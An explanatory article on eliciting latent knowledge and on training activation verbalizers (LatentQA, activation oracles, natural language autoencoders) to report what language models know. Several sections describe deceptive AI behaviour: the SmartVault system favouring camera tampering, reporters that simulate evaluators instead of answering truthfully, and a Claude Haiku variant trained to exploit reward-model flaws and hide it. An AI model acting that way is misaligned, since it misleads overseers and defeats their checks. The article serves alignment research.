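# Activation verbalizers as reporters for eliciting latent knowledge

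## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem is how to train an AI system to honestly report what it knows, including facts that its trainers cannot observe or verify. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment.

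The knowledge is latent to whoever asks the questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a drone that streams camera and laser scanner data to its operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone's software but cannot interpret the scanner's cloud of points, so the software may have much better estimates of the size and distance of nearby objects.

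ARC posed the problem for an imaginary security system. A similar problem now arises in practice with large language models, because researchers have begun to train *activation verbalizers*, language models that turn another model's internal state into text. A verbalizer seems to give a readable account of what a model knows, which a solution to ELK would have to provide. But the account may not be honest, and ARC's original example is still the easiest way to see why.

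### The SmartVault

The example is a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators and guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a *predictor*, a learned model that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record if the system took those actions. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then uses both models to evaluate many action sequences and executes one whose predicted footage looks good.

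People can judge the predicted footage without understanding the actions, some of which will be far too complicated for anyone to understand. One plan keeps the diamond on its pedestal, another replaces it with a convincing fake, and a third makes the camera show a diamond regardless of what is in the room. The predicted footage can be identical for all three. People will then judge the plans the same way, and nothing will steer the search toward the one that protects the diamond.

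However, the predictor's internal state is not the same in all these cases. To predict correctly what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must take the tampering into account, so its computation contains information that is absent from its output.

The owner could add more cameras, have them watch one another, or send someone in to look. Christiano and colleagues think these precautions are sensible but don't rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system may find plans that defeat all the sensors together, or that incapacitate the inspector and forge the report. The owner would then be in an arms race with their own security system. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. This question is about an object in a room, not the machine's intentions. If the answer is no, the owner can reject the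 plan without learning how the theft would have worked.

### Two reporters

The *reporter* is the component that would answer such questions. In ARC's setup it is a second output branch on the predictor. The predictor first works out what is happening and then turns the result into footage, while the reporter shares the first stage and turns its result into answers. To train the reporter, people need examples whose answers they are sure of. They can get these from simple situations, for instance by giving control of the vault to a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious to anyone watching. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer correctly there will keep doing so when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer follow events. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible on its face, because the predictor already understands the scene and the most natural way to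 answer may be to put that understanding into words.

To find out how it could fail, they suppose that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, which is a set of variables, or nodes, connected by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and each node has a probability distribution over its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. In the predictor's net, the action sequence is at the top and the first and second parts of the video are at the bottom. The nodes in between represent whatever affects the footage, which could be as low-level as the voltage on a wire or as high-level as whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fixes the action sequence and the first part of the video at their actual values, computes the joint probability distribution over all the other nodes, and outputs the distribution for the second part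 of the video. If it predicts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to appear somewhere in that joint distribution.

The people who label the training examples also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. They see both parts of the video and the action sequence, infer values for the nodes of their net, and answer each question from the relevant nodes.

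A reporter could get from the predictor's net to an answer in two ways. The *direct translator* computes each human node from the predictor's nodes, filling the human net with what a person should believe. Suppose the human net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is at that point. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human node accordingly. The *human simulator* carries over only the first part of the video, the action sequence and the predicted second part. It then runs the human inference procedure on these, filling the human net with what a person would believe after seeing that video and those actions.

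A little notation makes the difference exact. Let z be the distribution that the predictor has computed over its nodes, v₁ and v₂ the two parts of the video, a the action sequence and q a question. Let T be the translation from the predictor's nodes to human ones, H the inference that a person performs on seeing a video and an action sequence, and A the step from a completed human net to an answer. Then:

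- direct translator: A(q, T(z))
- human simulator: A(q, H(v₁, a, v₂))

The predictor generates the footage v₂ from its internal state z, so the human simulator also uses z, but only to determine what the camera would show. A reporter with access to the internal state may therefore still be dishonest.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the write-up of a contest held in early 2022, gives the simplest illustration, which uses two worlds with the same camera footage. In the first, the diamond is safe. In the second, a thief has it and has hacked the camera. Asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

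Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they can't specify T precisely, or even show that a suitable T always exists. Informally, they suggest that both nets predict well because both correspond somehow to reality, and that T should map the predictor's net to reality and then to the human net. This gets harder the less the predictor's concepts match human ones, but in the case of the diamond it is clear enough what T should produce.

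### Equal loss in training

Training adjusts a model to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the training examples. When the labelers fully understand a situation, they believe what they should believe, so T(z) and H(v₁, a, v₂) lead to the same answers and the two reporters have exactly the same loss. Collecting more examples of this kind does not help, because each one adds the same amount to both reporters' losses.

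If anything, the human simulator has an advantage. The labels came from people watching videos, so simulating those people is, in a sense, the correct way to reproduce the labels. If a labeler makes a mistake, the simulator will copy it and score better for doing so. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because even with flawless labels it is not obvious which of the two reporters training would produce.

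Friedl and colleagues prove that an honest reporter and a human simulator can perform equally well in training. They model training with a causal influence diagram, which is like a Bayes net with additional nodes for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. An answer counts as honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. Since the evaluator need not be a human, they replace the human simulator with an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would think true. If the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training situations but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training may produce the evaluation simulator. Their example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every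 label is right, the labels fit "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" equally well, and the two policies give different answers on code whose bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a dishonest outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, and it covers only strategies with no preference among equally successful agents. Actual training usually does have preferences, because the network's architecture and the optimization procedure make some solutions easier to reach than others. Developers can also add *regularization*, an extra pressure toward solutions of a certain kind. Christiano and colleagues likewise hold that any hope of generalizing from easy questions to hard ones must depend on regularization or on some hypothesis about which solutions training tends to find. Correct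 labels on easy cases therefore cannot by themselves make a reporter honest, and anyone who expects honesty has to identify something else that favors an honest reporter over a dishonest one that fits the labels equally well.

### Builder and breaker

ARC looks for that something else by playing a game with two roles. A *builder* proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker* describes a test case, which is a hypothetical account of how the predictor works and how the labelers reason. The builder says what reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder may then argue that the case is implausible, press for details and look for an inconsistency. If the argument succeeds, the breaker has to come up with another case. If it fails, the test case is a *counterexample* to the strategy, and the builder needs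 another one. The SmartVault discussion so far amounts to one round of this game, in which the builder proposed training on easy questions and the breaker won with the two Bayes nets and the human simulator.

A single counterexample is enough to reject a strategy, however improbable the case. One objection is that no real network reasons by tidy inference in one large Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that the assumption is neither inconsistent nor physically impossible, and that it would be strange for a strategy to work on realistic, messy predictors but fail on a simple one. They also expect messy predictors to do something like Bayes-net inference some of the time, along with much else, and see no reason why the mess would make honesty easier to obtain. They do limit which counterexamples the breaker can use. For example, they exclude a reporter that answers correctly except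 in 2022, when it says "banana", because they think realistic regularization would rule it out.

They insist on the worst case because they fear that a method which works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop a replacement. Focusing on the worst case also lets researchers test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

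The method doesn't show how often a strategy would fail in reality. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which opened the Alignment Research Center's contest, described ELK as unsolved in the worst case, with a counterexample to every strategy considered so far, and added that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". A counterexample is still a reason to withhold trust from a strategy until an argument or experiment rules out the bad reporter. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

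ARC received 197 proposals for the contest and awarded a total of $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions. It sorted the main types of proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. Many of the counterexamples relevant to activation verbalizers come from that collection.

### What counts as a failure

A breaker could win easily by asking the model something vague, or something it had never worked out. ARC therefore accepts a counterexample only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong.

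The model counts as understanding a question if it can predict how people would answer more or less arbitrary hypothetical questions that clarify the terms. Unambiguously wrong answers usually concern something concrete in a situation that is not a border case. For example, a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with the real one has clearly committed a robbery, but it is less clear whether someone who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years has done so.

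The hardest of these conditions to define is that the model knows better, and Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. They offer informal signs instead, the most important being that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question and that this correlation causes the model's lower loss. The SmartVault's predictor meets this test because it predicts the footage correctly by using a part of its state that tracks the tampering. Otherwise, they rely on human judgment case by case, arguing that existing strategies fail so plainly that people can recognize the failures without settling what knowledge is.

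In the LessWrong discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the problem, Charlie Steiner objected that a property like being "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, not only on the diamond. An AI system under pressure to find odd cases might find those in which the details of the human model matter. Cotra explained in the same discussion that the robber's technology may be beyond human comprehension, so long as people can comprehend the outcome, that the diamond is no longer in the room. This answers part of the objection. Steiner's point seems a fair warning about strategies that fail only in strange circumstances, but it does not excuse a strategy that yields a human simulator, which gives the wrong answer about an ordinary theft.

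ARC calls the resulting task the *narrow* version of ELK. It covers questions that already mean something to the person asking, and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. It does not require the model to teach people new concepts. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the boundary with a hypothetical man named Bob, whose brain contains tiny machines. When Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, he says "7" because the machines influenced a neuron. "It was random" is an acceptable explanation, since people have no better account of such choices anyway. But if she asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced the relevant part of his brain makes him say "Paris", it would be unambiguously wrong to report that he gave that answer because he learned it in school. People do have a model of how someone recalls a fact, and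 it no longer applies to Bob.

A narrow reporter will not expose manipulation so subtle that its effects look like chance, which ARC hopes to deal with by other means. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think that narrow answers may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because people who can reliably establish that they are alive, well and not deceived by their sensors can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves. They also require that the model with its reporter run about as fast as the original, do the original task about as well, and need a similar amount of computation to train.

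### From the vault to language models

A large language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which pass through a series of stages called *layers*. At each layer, the model computes an *activation* for each token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. If a language model has latent knowledge, its activations are the natural place to look for it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) treats ELK as a search for patterns in activations that robustly point to the truth even when the model's output is false or misleading.

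Researchers turn activations into sentences by *fine-tuning* a trained language model, which means training it further on examples of a more specific task. For example, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers.

An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to take the activations of another model, the *target model*, as input and produce text about them. It resembles a reporter because it describes in human language an internal state that may hold more than the target model's output reveals. The verbalizers in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* also answer arbitrary questions, as ARC's reporter does. Verbalizers share a weakness with the reporter, which can act as a human simulator and use the predictor's state only to recover the footage. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li,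 Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether verbalizers' descriptions convey anything about the target model's inner workings or only information about the text it was given.

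## How language models are trained to describe activations

An activation verbalizer starts as an ordinary language model, usually a copy of the target model. Its developers give it a way to take in activations and then train it to describe them in text. They need examples of correct descriptions, or at least a way to score the model's attempts. Both are hard to obtain, because nobody can look at a list of several thousand numbers and write down what it means. Every training method therefore relies on a substitute for the correct description, and the methods differ mainly in which substitute they use.

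### Putting an activation into a prompt

A language model looks up a vector, called an *embedding*, for each token in its prompt, and its layers then update these vectors in turn. Each layer can carry information from earlier tokens to later ones but not backward, so a token's activation can reflect only that token and the text before it.

If two models have the same architecture, an activation from one has as many entries as an embedding in the other, so a developer can put the activation where an embedding would go. The developer writes a prompt containing a *placeholder*, a token that only marks a position, and replaces its embedding with the activation. The rest of the prompt is ordinary text, such as a question about the activation. The verbalizer then continues the text one token at a time, as usual.

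Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, describe activations using a copy of the target model without further training, relying on its existing ability to interpret its own activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) consider such methods brittle because a middle layer's activations differ statistically from the embeddings that a model normally takes as input. They train the copy to handle this difference.

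### LatentQA

LatentQA is the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in natural language. To obtain questions with known answers, Pan and colleagues have the target model read a dialogue that contains a known instruction, called the *control*. The *stimulus* is a later user message that does not mention the instruction, and the *completion* is a reply that follows the instruction. Since the control specifies how the assistant should behave, it also determines the right answers to questions about that behavior.

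In one of their examples, the control asks the assistant to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. In the stimulus, the user is thinking about setting ambitious goals but feels hesitant. In the completion, the assistant boasts that it surpassed its own last goal without breaking a sweat. This dialogue yields three kinds of training item, which differ in the tokens whose activations the verbalizer receives:

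- The verbalizer receives the activations of the control. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentions a sense of self-assured victory.
- The verbalizer receives the activations of the stimulus but not of the control. The question is how the model will express itself when someone asks about past difficulties. The answer is that it should recount them with superiority and ease.
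- The verbalizer receives the activations of the stimulus and the completion but not of the control. The question is what the model should contribute to a conversation about realistic expectations. The answer is that others may need those, while for the model extraordinary outcomes are the norm.

Pan and colleagues mask the control's activations because the verbalizer might otherwise recover the words of the instruction from them and answer from that text, which is a form of *text inversion*. Masking makes this harder, but the target model still processes the control, and its layers carry information forward from the control to the stimulus. The stimulus activations therefore keep some trace of the instruction, and that trace may reflect the instruction's wording rather than any plan the target model has formed.

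Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, wrote almost all the text in the dataset. Pan and colleagues wrote a first list of controls by hand, and o1-preview added several thousand more, expanded each into a dialogue, and wrote questions and answers about the dialogue. It also wrote the completions, because it followed the controls more faithfully than the target model did. So when the verbalizer receives the activations of a completion, the target model produced them while reading a reply it did not write. The answers describe what a model that follows the instruction would do, whether or not the target model would have done it.

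The prompts for o1-preview include rules that make it harder for a verbalizer to score well by guessing while ignoring the activations. The stimulus must not reveal the control. For example, if the control asks for a paradoxical question, the prompt rules out a stimulus in which the user mentions a fascination with brain teasers and recommends one in which the user only asks for interesting thoughts. The questions must not mention the goal, and the answer must be impossible to deduce from the question alone.

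The finished dataset has 16,732 items. Of these, 4,670 give the assistant a goal and 3,359 give it a persona, such as a pirate. The other 8,703 give it a piece of information, for example a short story, and ask about that.

The target model in most of the experiments is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and the verbalizer starts as a copy of it. Pan and colleagues take activations from layer 15, near the middle of the target model, because they expect the middle layers to contain the richest information about meaning. They insert the activations at layer 0 of the verbalizer, which leaves it as many layers as possible to process them. Training then minimizes

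loss = −log p(answer | activations, question),

where p is the probability that the verbalizer assigns to the written answer. The loss falls as the verbalizer makes the words of that answer more likely. Nothing else enters the score, so an answer that describes the activation better than o1-preview's answer does would count as an error.

A verbalizer trained on a small or uniform dataset may memorize superficial links between activations and answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists this risk among the limitations of LatentQA. One remedy is to train on a larger and more varied dataset.

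### Activation oracles

In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and co-authors from Anthropic and several other institutions set out to train a verbalizer that could answer even questions quite unlike those in its training. They call such a model an *activation oracle*. They trained oracles for three open models, the largest of which was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

An oracle can take one activation or many, from different depths of the target model. Its prompt gives the number of the layer they come from, then one placeholder per activation, then the question. For three activations from layer 18, with question marks as placeholders, the prompt could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The developers insert the activations after the oracle's second layer, by adding to the vectors already there:

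h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the activation from the target model, h is the vector the oracle computed at the placeholder, h′ is the result, and ‖·‖ denotes a vector's length. The added vector points in the direction of v but is as long as h, so activations of different sizes all reach the oracle on the same scale. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's vector outright. When the oracle's developers tried replacement after the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew by a factor of about 100,000 during training, so the developers switched to addition. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 still uses replacement, at layer 0.

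The training data for the open models contain about one million examples. The smallest part is 64,000 items from the LatentQA dataset. Half keep the original format, with activations from every token in the chosen part of the dialogue, and the other half use a window of one to three tokens. A language model that can read the target model's instruction supplies the answers, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the method.

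Another 336,000 examples are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, which cover factual truth, relations between things, sentiment, gender, logical consistency, names and verb tense. In a typical example, the developers run the target model on the sentence "The city of Paris is in Italy" and take an activation from one of the last few tokens. They insert the activation into a prompt with the question "Is this statement true?" and train the oracle to answer "No". This answer comes from the dataset's label. The developers don't check whether the target model represents the sentence as false, although it probably does for a fact this familiar.

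In two-thirds of these examples, the oracle receives a single activation. Anthropic's paper gives text inversion as the reason, since it can solve many of the questions when activations from the whole text are available. An oracle that recovered the sentence about Paris could judge it from its own knowledge of geography, without using the target model's assessment. A single activation contains less of the text than a whole sequence does, but one near the end of a short sentence may still contain most of that sentence, so the precaution probably reduces the problem without removing it.

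The remaining 600,000 examples need no questions or labels, so developers can generate an unlimited number of them from any text. They take the activations from a stretch of text and train the oracle to produce the tokens just before or just after it. Given the activation for "Paris" in the example above, the oracle would have to produce "The city of" as the preceding tokens or "is in Italy" as the following ones. Half of the text comes from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. Each stretch is up to 20 tokens long according to the paper's main text, but up to 50 according to its appendix.

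Predicting earlier tokens teaches the oracle something different from predicting later ones. The target model read the earlier tokens, so predicting them trains the oracle directly in text inversion. The later tokens had no influence on the activation, which can at most contain the target model's predictions of them. But the oracle is scored against the actual text. If the target model predicted "France" after "Paris is in" and the text continued with "Italy", an oracle that reported the model's prediction would score lower than one that said "Italy".

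The loss is the same kind as in LatentQA. For the open models, the developers use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They switch the additional weights off to compute the target model's activations and on to run the oracle, so one copy of the original model serves as both target and oracle, which reduces the compute needed. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, and about 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion. The developers train each oracle on activations from the original target model and later use it, without retraining, on further fine-tuned versions of that model. They do not train it to express uncertainty, so it tends to produce an answer even when it has little information.

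### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and activation oracles can only learn from cases where the developers already have an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) consider this the core limitation of such methods, because it keeps the training narrow and relies on generalization for everything else. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) uses a second model in place of written answers. The verbalizer describes an activation in text, and the second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic calls this a round trip and scores the pair by how closely the rebuilt activation resembles the original.

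Both halves derive from the target model, and the verbalizer has the target's full architecture. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with instructions to act as a researcher who studies activation vectors and to describe the meaning of one vector in four or five snippets of text. The activation is multiplied by a constant and replaces one token's embedding in this prompt. The constant is large, perhaps because a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers relatively unchanged, though the developers have not tested this explanation carefully. The verbalizer receives one activation at a time, without a question, and writes a description of at most about 500 tokens.

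The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one the activations come from, usually about two-thirds of the way through. Its prompt presents the description as a summary of some text. A learned linear transformation with an added constant vector turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token of the prompt into an estimate of the original activation.

#### The warm start

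Training is unstable if the verbalizer and reconstructor both begin as plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of an embedding, so it writes nonsense, and the reconstructor has nothing useful to learn from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary supervised training, which they call the *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points, record the target model's activation at the last token of each, and have another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write a short analysis of the truncated text. They then train the verbalizer to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

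Claude Opus 4.5 receives only the text, not the activation, so it has to guess at the inner workings of a hypothetical model reading that text. In the prompt, the developers explain that a language model needs to predict what comes next, and ask for the four or five most important features it would use, in order of importance for predicting the next tokens. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text ends, and the last feature must describe the very end of the text. They suggest several types of feature, such as an unclosed parenthesis, the conventions of a genre, or a list with only two of its three expected items. The whole analysis may take up to 150 to 200 words. The developers remark that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They use it instead of asking for a plain summary because they want the verbalizer to start with something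 close to its eventual task.

In one of their examples, a passage about a Korean political purge in 1519 breaks off partway through a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's analysis begins with the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty, which appears twice earlier in the passage. It then covers the move to the next day's cabinet meeting, the formal style of a historical chronicle, and the likelihood of quoted speech, before returning to the unfinished word. The warm start treats this analysis as the correct description of the activation at "Jos", whether or not the activation contains that information.

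#### Training on reconstruction

After the warm start, the developers discard the analyses and train both halves to reduce the reconstruction error:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is an activation, z is a description the verbalizer writes for it, and AR(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from z. E is the average over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each. The developers first scale all activations to length one, so the error depends on their direction, not their original size.

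For the reconstructor, reducing L is ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as the correct outputs. The verbalizer needs a different method, because the choice of one word over another is not a smooth quantity that a small adjustment of the weights can improve directly. The developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out several outputs and becomes more likely to produce those with a higher reward. In the simplest form, the reward for a description is

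r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖².

In one training step on the activation at "Jos", the verbalizer might write a group of descriptions, one of which mentions a Korean court chronicle and another a Japanese one. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector. If the vector from the Korean description is closer to h, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like that one. The same step also updates the reconstructor's weights to move its outputs for all these descriptions closer to h. The verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as fixed, but the reconstructor changes from one step to the next, partly in response to the verbalizer's descriptions.

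Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the mean of all the activations, so the denominator is the error from guessing the mean every time. Such a guess has an FVE of 0, and a perfect copy has an FVE of 1. If guessing the mean gave an average squared error of 0.5 and the NLA reduced it to 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. FVE compares only vectors and does not measure what share of the description's sentences are true.

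The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and training on reconstruction then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. This second stage takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

#### The KL penalty

Nothing in L requires the description to be readable, or even to have anything to do with the activation in its ordinary meaning. Any text that the reconstructor can decode will do, including a private code between the two models. The developers therefore add a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. In reinforcement learning with language models, the penalized reward usually takes the form

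r(h, z) − β · KL(current model ‖ reference model),

where the reference is an earlier version of the model, often the one from the start of reinforcement learning, and the number β sets the strength of the penalty. A verbalizer under such a penalty can still change what it writes, but it has to gain enough in reconstruction to pay for each departure from its earlier habits.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the warm start and the KL penalty together keep the descriptions readable. The penalty does not measure whether a description is true. With the warm-started verbalizer as its reference, it would favor text that resembles Claude's analyses, including false statements in that style. The finished verbalizers still write short paragraphs with topic headings, as Claude Opus 4.5 did.

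#### Data and related designs

About 95 percent of the text used to train the Claude NLAs resembles pretraining text. The rest consists of transcripts from the post-training of earlier Claude models. For the NLAs the developers released for open models, half of the activations used in reinforcement learning came from chat data. Others have since trained NLAs with the released code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 web documents, and ran supervised training of the verbalizer, supervised training of the reconstructor and reinforcement learning once each.

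Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture in 2023 under the name Consistency Lens. Chalnev independently developed Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, which also pair a verbalizer with a reconstructor and use a supervised warm start, followed by reinforcement learning on reconstruction with a KL penalty.

Developers can also combine the training methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA verbalizers from four points in their training and fine-tuned them on the LatentQA dataset, which turned them into oracles that answer questions. These verbalizers were therefore also trained to match the answers that o1-preview wrote for Pan and colleagues.

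### Where the right answers come from

ARC's reporter learned from people who had watched the footage. Verbalizers learn mostly from programs and language models, which are in a similar position to ARC's labelers because they supply answers without examining the activation. Any fixed answer a verbalizer learns from comes from the text that the target model read, a label attached to that text, or a language model that had read it. Only the reconstruction stage of an NLA compares the verbalizer's description with the activation itself, using a reconstructor that is still being trained.

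| Training stage | What the verbalizer receives | What its score depends on | Who or what supplies the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Activations of the control, of the stimulus, or of the stimulus and completion; a question | Probability of the written answer | o1-preview, which wrote the dialogue and knows the control |
| Activation oracle: questions about instructions | Activations from all or a few tokens of part of a dialogue; a question | Probability of the written answer | A language model that can read the instruction |
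| Activation oracle: classification | Usually one activation from near the end of a text; a yes-or-no question | Probability of the correct "yes" or "no" | Labels in existing datasets |
| Activation oracle: nearby tokens | One activation or a short run of them; a request for the tokens before or after | Probability of the actual tokens | The text itself |
| NLA: warm start | One activation; a fixed request for a description | Probability of the written analysis | Claude Opus 4.5, which has read the text but not the activation |
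| NLA: reconstruction | One activation; the same fixed request | Distance between the original and rebuilt activations, plus the KL penalty | No written answer; the target model's activation is the standard, and the reconstructor determines how close a description comes to it |

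## What honest translation and human simulation mean for a verbalizer

ARC defined the direct translator and the human simulator for a system that predicts camera footage from the SmartVault. Both definitions also apply to a verbalizer once each part of the SmartVault setup has a counterpart.

The target model takes the place of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues chose a predictor because it is the cleanest case, but they think the problem applies almost word for word to any system that learns things in training because knowing them lowers its loss. A language model fits that description. The visible text, which is the prompt and any reply so far, takes the place of the footage. Anyone can read it, but it may omit things the model has worked out. The verbalizer is the reporter, and its labelers are mostly the programs and language models that supply its training answers.

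Let h be an activation, x the text that the target model has read, and q a question. The verbalizer never sees x, but it may be able to recover some version of it from h. Call that version x̂(h). T, H and A keep their meanings from the SmartVault: T translates the model's concepts into human ones, H is the labeler's inference from what is visible, and A answers q from the result. The two reporters are then:

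- direct translator: A(q, T(h))
- human simulator: A(q, H(x̂(h)))

The "human" being simulated is often a machine. For LatentQA, H is the answer o1-preview would give, so a verbalizer that recovers the text and imitates o1-preview perfectly is a human simulator in ARC's sense. This is harder than simulating the human in the vault example, where the simulator has the exact footage because the predictor generates it. If h preserves only fragments of the text, the verbalizer has to simulate a labeler given only those fragments.

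### Where the comparison is loose

ARC's reporter has access to everything the predictor has computed. A verbalizer often gets one activation, from one layer and one token, which may lack much of the information in the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered this problem with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive. Its developers had first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score replies during training. They had then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models. Those from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned the particular habits the model had acquired.

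If the information was missing from the later layer, it would be odd to call those NLAs dishonest. A verbalizer can be honest about the activation (it translates what h contains) without being honest about the model (its answers match what the model knows anywhere in its computation). ELK requires honesty about the model, but reading one activation can only guarantee honesty about that activation. The restriction may also help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer with a single activation is less able to add its own inferences than a model that reads the whole transcript.

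Another difference is that ARC's reporter is a branch of the predictor, while a verbalizer is a complete language model with its own knowledge of the world. For the model with the hidden motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized the NLA from the altered model, as they would when auditing a production model. The NLA's training text contained none of the documents about the Oxford study, but its initial weights already held some knowledge of them. When a description named the study, the name could have come from the activation, the verbalizer's weights or both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training eliciting the target's latent knowledge. That seems fair, because the verbalizer's weights came from the target, so an auditor learns something true about the target whichever source the name came from. But the description doesn't establish that the model was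 using this knowledge at that token.

The questions also differ in whether anyone can check the answers directly. Someone could, in principle, find out whether the diamond is on the pedestal by going to look. Verbalizers often get questions about the target model's own state, which nobody can check that way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle about a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden property: "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues study the same kind of belief in Claude Opus 4.6 and call the true belief unobservable. They can only change things that should strengthen or weaken it, such as how realistic a test looks, and see whether the NLA's reports move in the expected direction.

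ARC's informal criteria for a clear failure first require that the question be unambiguously about something in the outside world. Questions about what a model believes do not meet this condition, so the narrow version of ELK does not strictly cover many of the questions people ask verbalizers. Those questions are still worth asking, but it is much harder to prove that an answer to one of them is wrong.

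### Auditing and selecting by the answers

ELK and current practice also differ in what people do with the answers. In the SmartVault, a search procedure considers many plans, and each plan's evaluation depends partly on the reporter. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the reporter is a human simulator, the system again has an incentive to tamper with the sensors wherever tampering would fool a person. The search can favor tampering without any intention to deceive, just by keeping the plans that get good answers.

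Suppose a search considers 10,000 plans, the reporter wrongly labels 100 of them safe, and those 100 score best on everything else, perhaps because faking a result is easier than achieving it. The search then picks one of those 100, even though the reporter is right about 99 percent of the plans. ELK needs answers that remain true under this kind of selection, and high average accuracy is poor evidence of that.

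Investigators have so far used verbalizers mainly for *auditing*, which means examining an existing model for hidden knowledge or bad behavior. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In one such case, NLA descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, despite thin evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then suspected, and later found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

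In this case, the investigators got a hypothesis from the NLA, and the training data independently supported it. A false description would have wasted some of their time. No one had selected the model for the descriptions it produced, so there was no particular reason for the NLA's errors to concentrate in the cases that mattered most. A verbalizer can therefore be a good auditing tool without solving ELK.

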